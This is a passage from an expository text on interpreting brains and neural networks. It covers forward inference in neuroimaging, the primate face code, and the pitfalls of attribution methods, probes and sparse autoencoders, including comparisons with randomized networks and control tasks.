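In *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (2006), the neuroscientist Richard Henson describes how imaging can help researchers choose between theories. They find two tasks that use the same processes according to one theory, but differ in at least one process according to a second. If the tasks produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the result favours the second theory. Henson calls this method "forward inference", a narrower use of the term than in the previous section, where it meant any step from a mental process to brain activity.

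Henson counts a difference in brain activity between two tasks as qualitative only if it varies significantly from region to region, as when one region responds more to the first task and another responds more to the second. A stronger response to one task is not enough, because a single process working harder could raise activity everywhere it operates, and the increase might reach statistical significance in only some regions because the measurements were noisier in others. Both regions must also rise above a baseline, or both fall below it, in at least one of the tasks. Otherwise one process might be exciting one region while suppressing the other.

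The argument assumes that, within the experiment, the same process does not use different regions under different conditions. Unlike a strong reverse inference, it does not need any region to be selective for one process. Henson remarks that in the extreme case it does not matter which regions differ. His answer to Coltheart therefore barely answers Fodor's complaint about location, because the evidence comes from whether the patterns differ, not from where they are.

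Research on reasoning provides an example. Someone who learns that robins have a certain enzyme might conclude that sparrows have it too. People may accept this as an induction because it is fairly plausible, but it is not a valid deduction, since it could be false even if the premise is true. Single-process theories hold that people judge both kinds of argument with the same mental process, for example by building a mental model of the premises or estimating probabilities. Dual-process theories hold that people use both quick associations and slower analysis, and rely on them to different degrees for the two kinds of judgment.

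Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, reviewed four studies that scanned people doing both deduction and induction. Three of them used the same arguments for both and changed only the question, so the wording of the arguments could not explain their results. All four studies found somewhat different patterns of activity for deduction and induction. In three, induction produced more activity in the left frontal cortex, though in different parts of it. Heit concluded that the results make a good case for dual-process theories.

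The case for two processes is weaker than four results out of four might suggest. A difference almost anywhere in the brain can count in favour of two processes, while a single-process theory is supported only if there is no difference at all. Even then the support is poor, since a study with too few volunteers may miss a difference that exists. Activity could also differ for other reasons, such as people answering "yes" more often to one of the questions. Forward inference does not require the three left frontal results to match, but a real extra process should probably appear in roughly the same place each time.

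Other researchers tried to test theories of reasoning by predicting where brain activity would occur. They expected it in the left hemisphere if people reason with sentence-like rules and in the right if they reason with spatial models. The results were mixed, and Heit doubts that anyone would have given up a theory because of them. Some researchers suggested that left-hemisphere activity fits spatial models too, since people have to understand the words of an argument before they can model it. As Fodor would have expected, the theories predicted more about whether two tasks differ than about where in the brain they happen.

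A forward inference also depends on which theories are being compared, as Henson found in his research on memory. Volunteers in a scanner looked at words and said whether they remembered seeing each one earlier or just found it familiar. A region called the posterior cingulate was more active for remembered words, and a right frontal region was more active for familiar ones. This favoured the theory that there are two kinds of memory over the theory that there is one kind, which varies in strength. But in a later experiment, the right frontal region was most active when people were unsure of their answer, whether they thought the word was old or new. The region might have been checking doubtful memories, so a theory with one kind of memory and a separate checking process could explain both experiments.

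In a separate reply to Coltheart, Henson (2006) reported that further studies, which controlled for such decisions, again supported the existence of two kinds of memory. He did not think any one experiment could settle the question, and pointed out that researchers also dispute the behavioural results Coltheart considered decisive. In his view, researchers choose between theories as evidence accumulates, and brain scans are one more source of evidence.

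### One region with many functions

Even a successful forward inference doesn't show what each region does. Michael Anderson's *After Phrenology* (2014) argues that researchers shouldn't expect to eventually assign one function to each region, because of neural reuse, the brain's tendency to use the same regions in different combinations for many tasks.

*Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (de Wit and Matheson, 2022) reviews evidence that one brain region can serve different functions. In one experiment, sighted people wore blindfolds and spent five days learning to read braille. Magnetic pulses applied to the back of the brain, which normally processes vision, then affected their sense of touch. Reading must reuse regions that evolved for other purposes, because writing is only a few thousand years old and evolution has not had time to produce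 a region for it. Dividing the brain more finely does not give each part a single function either, since even a single neuron in a roundworm can serve sensation or movement, depending on what the animal and its other neurons are doing.

Reuse rules out many simple labels, such as "the language area", but a region could still perform one operation that many tasks need. For example, tool use and speech activate strongly overlapping areas, and one group of researchers suggested that these areas produce complex learned movements, which both activities involve. On this view, which De Wit and Matheson call weak contextualism, the tasks a region serves depend on the context, but its operation stays the same.

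They defend a stronger version, in which the operation changes too. Their example, from the philosopher Colin Klein, is a piston in a truck with an engine brake. Normally the piston transmits power from burning fuel to the wheels. When the brake is on, the wheels drive the piston, which slows the truck by compressing air. Context may also change what counts as a part. In a 2020 study by Mehraveh Salehi and colleagues, the boundaries of functional brain regions shifted in reproducible ways when people changed tasks. If that is generally true, both the function and the location of a brain region can change with context.

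The piston example does not quite prove the stronger claim, because the piston compresses gas in both cases and someone could call that its one operation. That description would fit both cases but leave out whether the engine was driving the wheels or the wheels were driving the engine. De Wit and Matheson make a similar complaint about proposals for the hippocampus, which has a role in memory, navigation and imagination. Descriptions broad enough to cover all three, such as "scene construction", could apply to many other parts of the brain. They also argue that a future task might always reveal a new function, which is a reason to treat any assignment of function as provisional, but not to think that every assignment is wrong.

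Reuse also affects forward inference, because if one region can perform several operations, two tasks that activate it equally may still use different processes. Researchers can therefore conclude even less from finding no difference. The opposite problem is degeneracy, in which different structures produce the same behaviour. When native Chinese speakers and native English speakers did the same simple arithmetic equally well, their patterns of brain activity differed markedly. They may have used different methods, or the same method in different places. Henson's assumption rules out the second possibility within an experiment, but a scan alone cannot show that the assumption is true.

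### Location as a first draft

In *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, Ylikoski responds to sceptics of localization such as Uttal and Coltheart by defending Bechtel and Richardson's view that it is a useful but fallible strategy. Ylikoski concedes that assigning a whole ability to one part of the brain explains little, but is more hopeful about complex localization, which assigns smaller tasks to separate parts.

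Researchers can learn more from a simple localization when it fails than when it succeeds, because they can ask what it left out. They also need a psychological theory from the start to know what to look for. Findings about the brain can then rule out some versions of the theory and suggest new ones.

The strategy works only if the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that each part's behavior depends more on what happens inside it than on its interactions with other parts. Nobody knows how far this holds for thinking. Uttal writes in *Response to Bechtel and Lloyd* that he and two of his critics agreed that the existence of cognitive modules was still an open question. They disagreed about whether to keep looking for them. Ylikoski thinks that trying is the only way to find out, and that researchers should start worrying if they fail repeatedly. This is reasonable, but it doesn't specify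 how many failures would be enough.

### From face patches to a code for faces

Research on how the brain processes faces has gone further than most from locating a function towards explaining it. By the early 1980s, Charles Gross and colleagues had found neurons in the temporal lobes of monkeys that responded much more to faces than to other objects. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used fMRI to find a face-selective area in the human brain, and later scans revealed several face-selective patches in macaques. When Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues recorded from one of these patches in 2006, 97% of the neurons that responded to images were selective for faces.

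This localization is unusually clean, but it left open how the neurons represent a face. Each neuron might respond most to one particular face, and less to others the more they differ from it. Or each might measure one way in which faces vary, without responding most to any particular face. Neurons of either kind would respond to faces but not to teapots, and either kind could be in the same patch.

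In 2010 Freiwald and Tsao compared the patches and reported that neurons in the middle ones mostly responded to faces seen from particular angles. Further forward, many neurons responded similarly to left and right profiles, and in the most anterior patch many responded to the same person from almost any angle. Different patches apparently handled different stages of recognition, which made this a complex localization.

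Le Chang and Tsao then tested the code itself in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017). They started with 200 photographs of faces and marked landmarks, such as the outlines of the eyes and mouth, whose positions gave each face's shape. They warped every photograph to the same average shape, so that the remaining differences were in appearance, including skin tone and texture. They summarized shape with 25 numbers and appearance with another 25, which made each face a point in a 50-dimensional space. They generated 2,000 new faces from this space and showed them to two macaques while recording from 205 neurons in the middle and most anterior patches.

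A simple formula predicted much of each neuron's response:

firing rate ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

The x values are the face's 50 coordinates, and b and the weights w are constants for that neuron. The weights define an axis in the space of faces, and only a face's position along this axis affects the response. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and 1 on the first two coordinates and zero on the rest. A face whose first two coordinates are (3, 0) and one whose first two are (1, 4) both add 6 to the neuron's firing rate, even if the faces look very different.

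Chang and Tsao found that a neuron's responses changed steadily along its axis and stayed nearly flat in directions at right angles to it. A neuron tuned to one particular face should instead respond less as faces move away from that face in any direction. They then created faces that looked very different but had the same position on a neuron's axis, and the neuron responded to them almost identically. This is strong evidence against grandmother cells in these patches. The middle patches carried more information about shape, and the anterior patch carried more about appearance.

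Chang and Tsao also used the neurons' responses to work out a face's coordinates, and from these they reconstructed faces that closely resembled the ones the monkeys had seen. Like a successful probe, the reconstructions show only that the information can be read from the neurons. The evidence for the code comes from its predictions about individual neurons, which differed from those of the rival account. Knowing where the patches were told Chang and Tsao where to put their electrodes, but it could not have decided between the two accounts.

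The formula does not show that the brain uses these particular 50 numbers, because 50 independent mixtures of them, with adjusted weights, would predict the same firing rates. Chang and Tsao's recordings also do not show how earlier areas compute a face's position from an image, or whether a monkey relies on this code when it recognizes another monkey.

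## Reading an attribution result

Chang and Tsao had to show monkeys many faces to find out what changed the firing of each neuron. In an artificial network, a computer can calculate the output's sensitivity to every input at once, because training already depends on this calculation. Researchers often display attribution scores based on these sensitivities as a heat map over an image or a sentence.

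### From gradients to integrated gradients

The simplest score is this sensitivity, called the gradient. In the formula 3x₁ + 2x₂, the gradients are 3 and 2 whatever the inputs are. Researchers often multiply each gradient by the input's value to get that input's contribution. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, the contributions are 3 and 20.

This works for a linear formula, but a network's gradients vary from one input to the next. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network with one input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

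Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline chosen to contain no information, such as a black image or, for text, a list of zeros in place of each word. A program follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradients along the way. The score for input i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the tiny network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 between the baseline and the input gives the correct score of 1.

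Integrated gradients is complete, meaning that the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. A score is therefore a share of that difference, and a different baseline can change it. With a black baseline, for instance, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels score zero even if the network recognizes a black cat by its colour.

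A neutral baseline is harder to find for a language model, which is never trained on a string of zeros. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the gradients near a baseline of zeros are large and distorted, and that they dominate the average. In one example, integrated gradients assigned far too much influence to the first words of a prompt and obscured the word that decided the answer, "Columbia".

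### What equal scores can hide

Suppose one network multiplies two numbers and another averages them. Both output 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). At each point on the path between these points, both inputs have the same value, α. The multiplying network's gradient for either input is the value of the other input, α, which has a mean of one half over the path. The averaging network's gradient for either input is one half everywhere. Integrated gradients therefore gives each input a score of one half in both networks.

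At (1, 0), however, the product is 0 and the average is 0.5. If a 1 meant that a safety check had passed, the first network would output 0 unless both checks passed, while the second would output 0.5 if only one did.

Any other complete method that gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs would also fail to distinguish these networks. The inputs are interchangeable in both, and completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1, so each score must be one half. The plain gradient at (1, 1) does distinguish them, since with respect to each input it is 1 for the product and one half for the average. But it can't distinguish the product from x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has the same output and gradients at (1, 1), although it outputs −1 instead of 0 at (0, 0).

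Sensible attribution rules can give different results for the same network and input. For a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients at (1, 3) gives all the credit to the 1. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

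They also required implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores, however they compute it. This is reasonable for deciding which inputs to credit, but it means that integrated gradients on the inputs can never show which of two algorithms a network uses if both always give the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

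### Scores for internal parts

The same calculation works on a network's activations. When activation patching changes an activation from a to a′, the true effect is the change in some result M, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient:

true effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

Measuring the true effects takes a separate run for every part. According to *RelP* (2025), attribution patching estimates them all with only two forward passes and one backward pass. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that attribution patching is the same as the older gradient-times-input method, and equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step. It therefore shares the weakness of the plain gradient. If M were the tiny network above, patching an activation from 2 to 0 would lower the output by 1, but the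 estimate would be 0.

The estimates can be poor in real models too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak correlation with the true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) checked 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important parts, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the patch. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by estimate would have discarded it.

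Zhang and Wang reduced the error by also calculating how the gradient changes along the path. On one task, which requires a model to choose a number greater than another, the error fell from 7.4% to 0.6%. On factual recall, the error for one small model fell only from 69% to 64%, even with five correction steps. The same parts tend to have similar errors on different prompts, so Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched a sample exactly and used its errors to correct the other estimates. This cut the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%.

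Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate effects for single parts do not guarantee an accurate circuit. In the product network, for example, changing either input from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. Changing both also lowers it by only 1, although the separate effects add up to 2.

### Heat maps of randomized networks

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several popular methods on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones. One experiment randomized the layers cumulatively, starting nearest the output and working back, and another randomized one layer at a time. A map that depended on what the network had learned should have changed a great deal.

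The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when all the network's weights were random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps together.

With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization because both methods multiply by the input. However, so many scores had switched between positive and negative that the map's correlation with the original was close to zero.

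In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize them. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model.

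Later work made the failures look less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. A picture of one object on a plain background leaves little else to highlight. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and produced clearly different maps for a random network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites 2023 research showing that similarity scores can also stay misleadingly high, because randomizing a network from the top down preserves some of the input's structure.

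Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparisons with randomized networks for other methods too, including probes, but calls this a very low bar. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard fMRI analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in the brain of a dead salmon. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

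### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, a large class of attribution methods cannot support predictions about what would happen if an input changed, although people often use attribution this way. For example, if one of these methods gives income a positive score in a loan decision, the score alone does not show that earning more would help the applicant.

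The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The theorem also requires the baseline to give some weight to values outside the range of changes the user cares about. The possible models must include ones that behave in any specified way inside that range and follow straight-line segments outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do.

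Two models with one input each illustrate the proof. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know what happens between 0.8 and 1.2. Model A outputs its input unchanged. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls to 1 at an input of 1 and 0.8 at an input of 1.2. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both, even though raising it slightly increases A's output and decreases B's.

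In general, for any behaviour g near the input and any score φ, some model has exactly that behaviour and that score. Someone who uses the scores to decide between two behaviours, g₀ and g₁, therefore faces this limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting g₀, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting g₁, both for the worst-case model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit.

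Because the theorem concerns the worst case, the scores might still work on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

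Despite the theorem, attribution works for linear models, and the plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. A user can also run the model on changed inputs and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues considered a model with ten inputs whose output never changes too abruptly. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

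### Tests on language models

To test attribution on a language model, researchers often keep the words with the highest scores, remove the others and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) added a comparison with random words. It tested seven models on four English tasks, using scores from gradients and from attention, and compared the top 20% of tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. With the other tokens deleted, the top-scoring tokens did worse than the random sets more than half the time in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Most of these failures involved gradient scores, which were often higher for words such as "a" than for words such as "gorgeous" in a film review.

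The results also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed words. In one task, the model Llama 3.2 judged how two sentences were logically related. Its attention scores beat the random sets 86% of the time when they deleted the other words, but only 43% when they replaced them with words from other examples. They also found no detectable relation between passing the test and matching the words people marked as important, so a sensible-looking heat map is poor evidence of accuracy.

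Different tests can lead to different conclusions. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that existing methods did much worse on film reviews in which many words expressed the sentiment, whereas Basu and Chakraborty got some of their best results on long film reviews. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that one common pair of measures can be unfair to methods whose scores have different averages. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent, one of which only checks completeness, a property that integrated gradients has by construction.

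Attribution has had some success with realistic errors. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first wrong token in a model's answer and an alternative token that would have corrected the answer, then attributed the model's preference for the wrong token. They found a suitable pair for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The scores were informative for some of these, but Tan and colleagues describe the method as "not universally applicable".

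*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the attribution scores of 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of steering them. The size of a feature's score correlated with the size of its effect at only 0.26 to 0.28, and the sign of the score hardly predicted the direction of the effect.

### From a score to a claim

An input can correctly receive a high score without carrying any information about the concept by itself. Suppose one microphone records a voice and traffic noise, and a second records only the traffic. A model that subtracts the second signal from the first uses both, but the second recording alone contains no information about the voice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that integrated gradients, SHAP and several other methods assign importance to such inputs, called suppressor variables. A high score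 for the second microphone correctly shows that the model uses it, but doesn't show that it recorded the voice.

A good attribution score can therefore support the second claim on the ladder, that the system uses this part, without supporting the first. The score applies to one output and one baseline, so a claim about a whole behaviour needs similar results on many inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that such scores predict the effects of interventions, and that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or activations those interventions create.

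An attribution result that met that standard would still not show what a part does or how the parts work together. Attribution graphs, which link the scores of parts in different layers, are an attempt to describe how the parts work together, and they need their own tests.

Attribution is most useful for choosing which parts to patch, since a researcher can check a high score directly. Low scores are riskier because researchers seldom check them. In an example Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. But an input can also score zero because the output has levelled off, the input equals the baseline, or its effects along the path cancel out.

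## Reading a probe result

Probing tests whether a simple formula can recover a concept the researcher has chosen, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A high score doesn't always mean that the network learned the concept, because the probe may have learned it instead, or an untrained network might have given the same score. Even if training did put the information in the activations, the network may not use it.

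### Training and scoring a linear probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They ran the sentences through ELMo, an early language model, and recorded a list of activations, h, for each word. A linear probe turns this list into 45 scores:

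scores = A h + b

The grid of weights A has one row for each tag, and b has one constant for each tag. The probe converts the scores into probabilities and picks the most probable tag. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct tags more probable, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Hewitt and Liang trained their linear probe on 39,832 sentences, and it correctly tagged 97.2% of the words in other sentences.

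The test has to use new sentences because a probe with enough weights can fit any labels. The standard small version of BERT has 768 activations per token at each layer. Given one token's activations from each of 300 sentences, a linear probe could almost always fit labels chosen by coin toss, but it would be right only about half the time on new sentences. If the concept is a number, such as a city's latitude, researchers usually report R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

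Even a perfect score on new examples may result more from the probe's computation than from the network's. In the earlier digit example, the adder and the table both receive two digits. If the digits arrive as plain numbers, a linear probe can predict their sum perfectly by giving each digit a weight of 1. The probe would therefore find the sum inside the table, even though the table never adds the digits.

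### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes the dead salmon experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers put the fish in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to identify each person's emotion. Then they looked for voxels, the small volumes into which a scanner divides the brain, whose signal differed between viewing periods and rest periods.

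Bennett and colleagues used a threshold that a voxel with no real response would pass about once in 1,000 tests. Of the 8,064 voxels they tested, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. On average, about eight would pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives tend to cluster and can look like an active region. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much looser threshold.

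Every major software package for brain imaging already included such corrections. In a longer article with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of the 260 relevant studies published in the journal NeuroImage in 2008 (74%) used them, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

Méloux and colleagues found something similar in a BERT model with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Without a correction for the number of tests, some of the correlations were statistically significant. A correction would remove these, but it wouldn't rule out a real effect, because a probe can reliably beat chance on new reviews even though the network has learned nothing.

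This is possible because a random network still gives each word its own consistent pattern of numbers. The average of these patterns over a review therefore depends on which words the review contains. The probe can learn from the labels that the pattern for "awful" usually goes with negative reviews, in which case the knowledge about sentiment is in the probe.

### Comparing with randomized networks

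To make the comparison that Méloux and colleagues recommend, a researcher makes B copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights, trains a new probe on each, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of randomized networks scoring at least as well) / (B + 1)

If two out of 20 randomized networks match the trained one, p is 3/21, or about 0.14. If none do, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the lowest p possible with 20 randomized networks. With 100 networks, the minimum is about 0.0099.

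Researchers who test every layer also have to correct for the number of tests, as the salmon study showed. BERT-base has 12 layers, so the simplest correction divides 0.05 by 12, which gives a threshold of about 0.0042. A p-value that low requires comparing the result with at least 239 randomized networks.

Méloux and colleagues tried their test on three concepts:

- **Sentiment.** They trained probes on BERT's activations for 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomized networks, although the advantage grew in later layers.
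- **Parts of speech.** They used 500 sentences and the same model. Only the middle layers passed, and their advantage over randomized networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.
- **Geography.** They predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on the places' names. Here they randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model first assigns to tokens. Probes on these partly randomized networks still reached an R² of about 0.38, so much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better.

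A few words are enough to identify the sentiment of many reviews, so a probe can do well with any network that keeps the words distinct. The sentiment probe's scores are therefore not evidence that BERT learned more than that, but the result doesn't rule it out.

The right comparison depends on the claim. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while randomizing all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything to them. Méloux and colleagues also suggest comparing the network with partly trained versions of itself, or randomly rotating its activations. Rotation would be useless for a linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and get the same score.

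### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. This is unrelated to the selectivity of a brain region.

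| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest could memorize nearly everything. On another task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a large probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the probe reliably helped prevent memorization, but dropout, the most popular method, did not.

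Control tasks can also change where a concept seems to be. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real tags and on random tags was larger for the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself. A researcher who picked the layer with the highest accuracy might therefore have found where words are easiest to identify rather than where the model best represents parts of speech.

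*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as that baseline. A control task always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The control may therefore be a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like real language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which control tasks gave a misleading result. One kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. This made it look like the least selective method in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations cannot help a probe learn random tags. Activations can help if they make each word easy to identify, because the probe then has less to work out before it can memorize the word's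 tag.

A good control has to test for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from language models' written reasoning to predict whether patching an activation into another run would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have done well from position alone. To check this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better than their controls, so they were using more information than position.

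### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Features from sparse autoencoders need a similar comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe each feature from texts that activated it. That model then used each description to judge which words in other examples activated the feature.

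In many settings, the descriptions of features from random models were about as accurate as those from trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. In one control, Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and accuracy fell to about chance. So a consistent pattern for each word seems enough to produce features with accurate descriptions.

Such a description may be correct even if the network did not learn the feature from training. For example, a feature in a random network might respond only to the word "river", and "responds to the word river" would describe it well. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while most features in random models kept responding to one or a few tokens. The average description score did not show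 this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but fixed some parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random values during training. These autoencoders did about as well as normal ones on descriptions of features (0.87 against 0.90), on reading concepts from individual features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

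The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal by turning each feature's direction up to about 37 degrees from its random start. Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence from artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed most of the rare ones.

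### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have often assumed that if they can decode information from patterns of brain activity, they have strong evidence that those patterns represent the information. The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein named this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argued that it is false. A decoder can pick up any difference between the patterns, including differences that the rest of the brain cannot detect or does not use. Activity represents something to the brain only if other parts of the brain can use that activity.

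*A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* argues that this popular decoding method does not reliably show which information the brain uses or where that information is, partly because the rule a classifier learns varies from one scanning run to the next. Like Weiskopf, *Mental state decoders* (2024) argues that fMRI decoders cannot separate the brain's mechanisms from their side effects, but it also doubts that they will ever be suitable for real-world decisions.

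Connecting the decoder to behaviour gives better evidence. A classifier separates two categories with a boundary, and some pictures produce brain activity close to it. If people rely on the same signal, they should find those pictures harder to categorize. A 2018 study by Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues use as an example, found that only some decodable signals predicted how people categorized objects.

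The signals that failed to predict behaviour are poor candidates for what people were using. The signals that did predict it are better candidates, but they could still be side effects. To settle this, researchers would have to change the signals, which is much easier in an artificial network.

### Information a network doesn't need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested whether networks encode information that is useless for their task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every example had the same tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. Other versions held constant whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. When the models also learned their word embeddings from scratch, probes for these properties scored about the same whether or not the task required them.

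The study also used artificial strings of letters in which one letter was present or absent at random. Probes could still detect that letter from the networks' activations more accurately than chance.

Different inputs usually produce different activations, and ordinary training does not penalize a network for keeping information it doesn't need. A probe for tense can therefore succeed because the network never discarded that information.

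### Erasing what a probe reads

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a network uses a property by removing it and seeing whether the network's predictions change. If they don't, the network presumably did not need the property.

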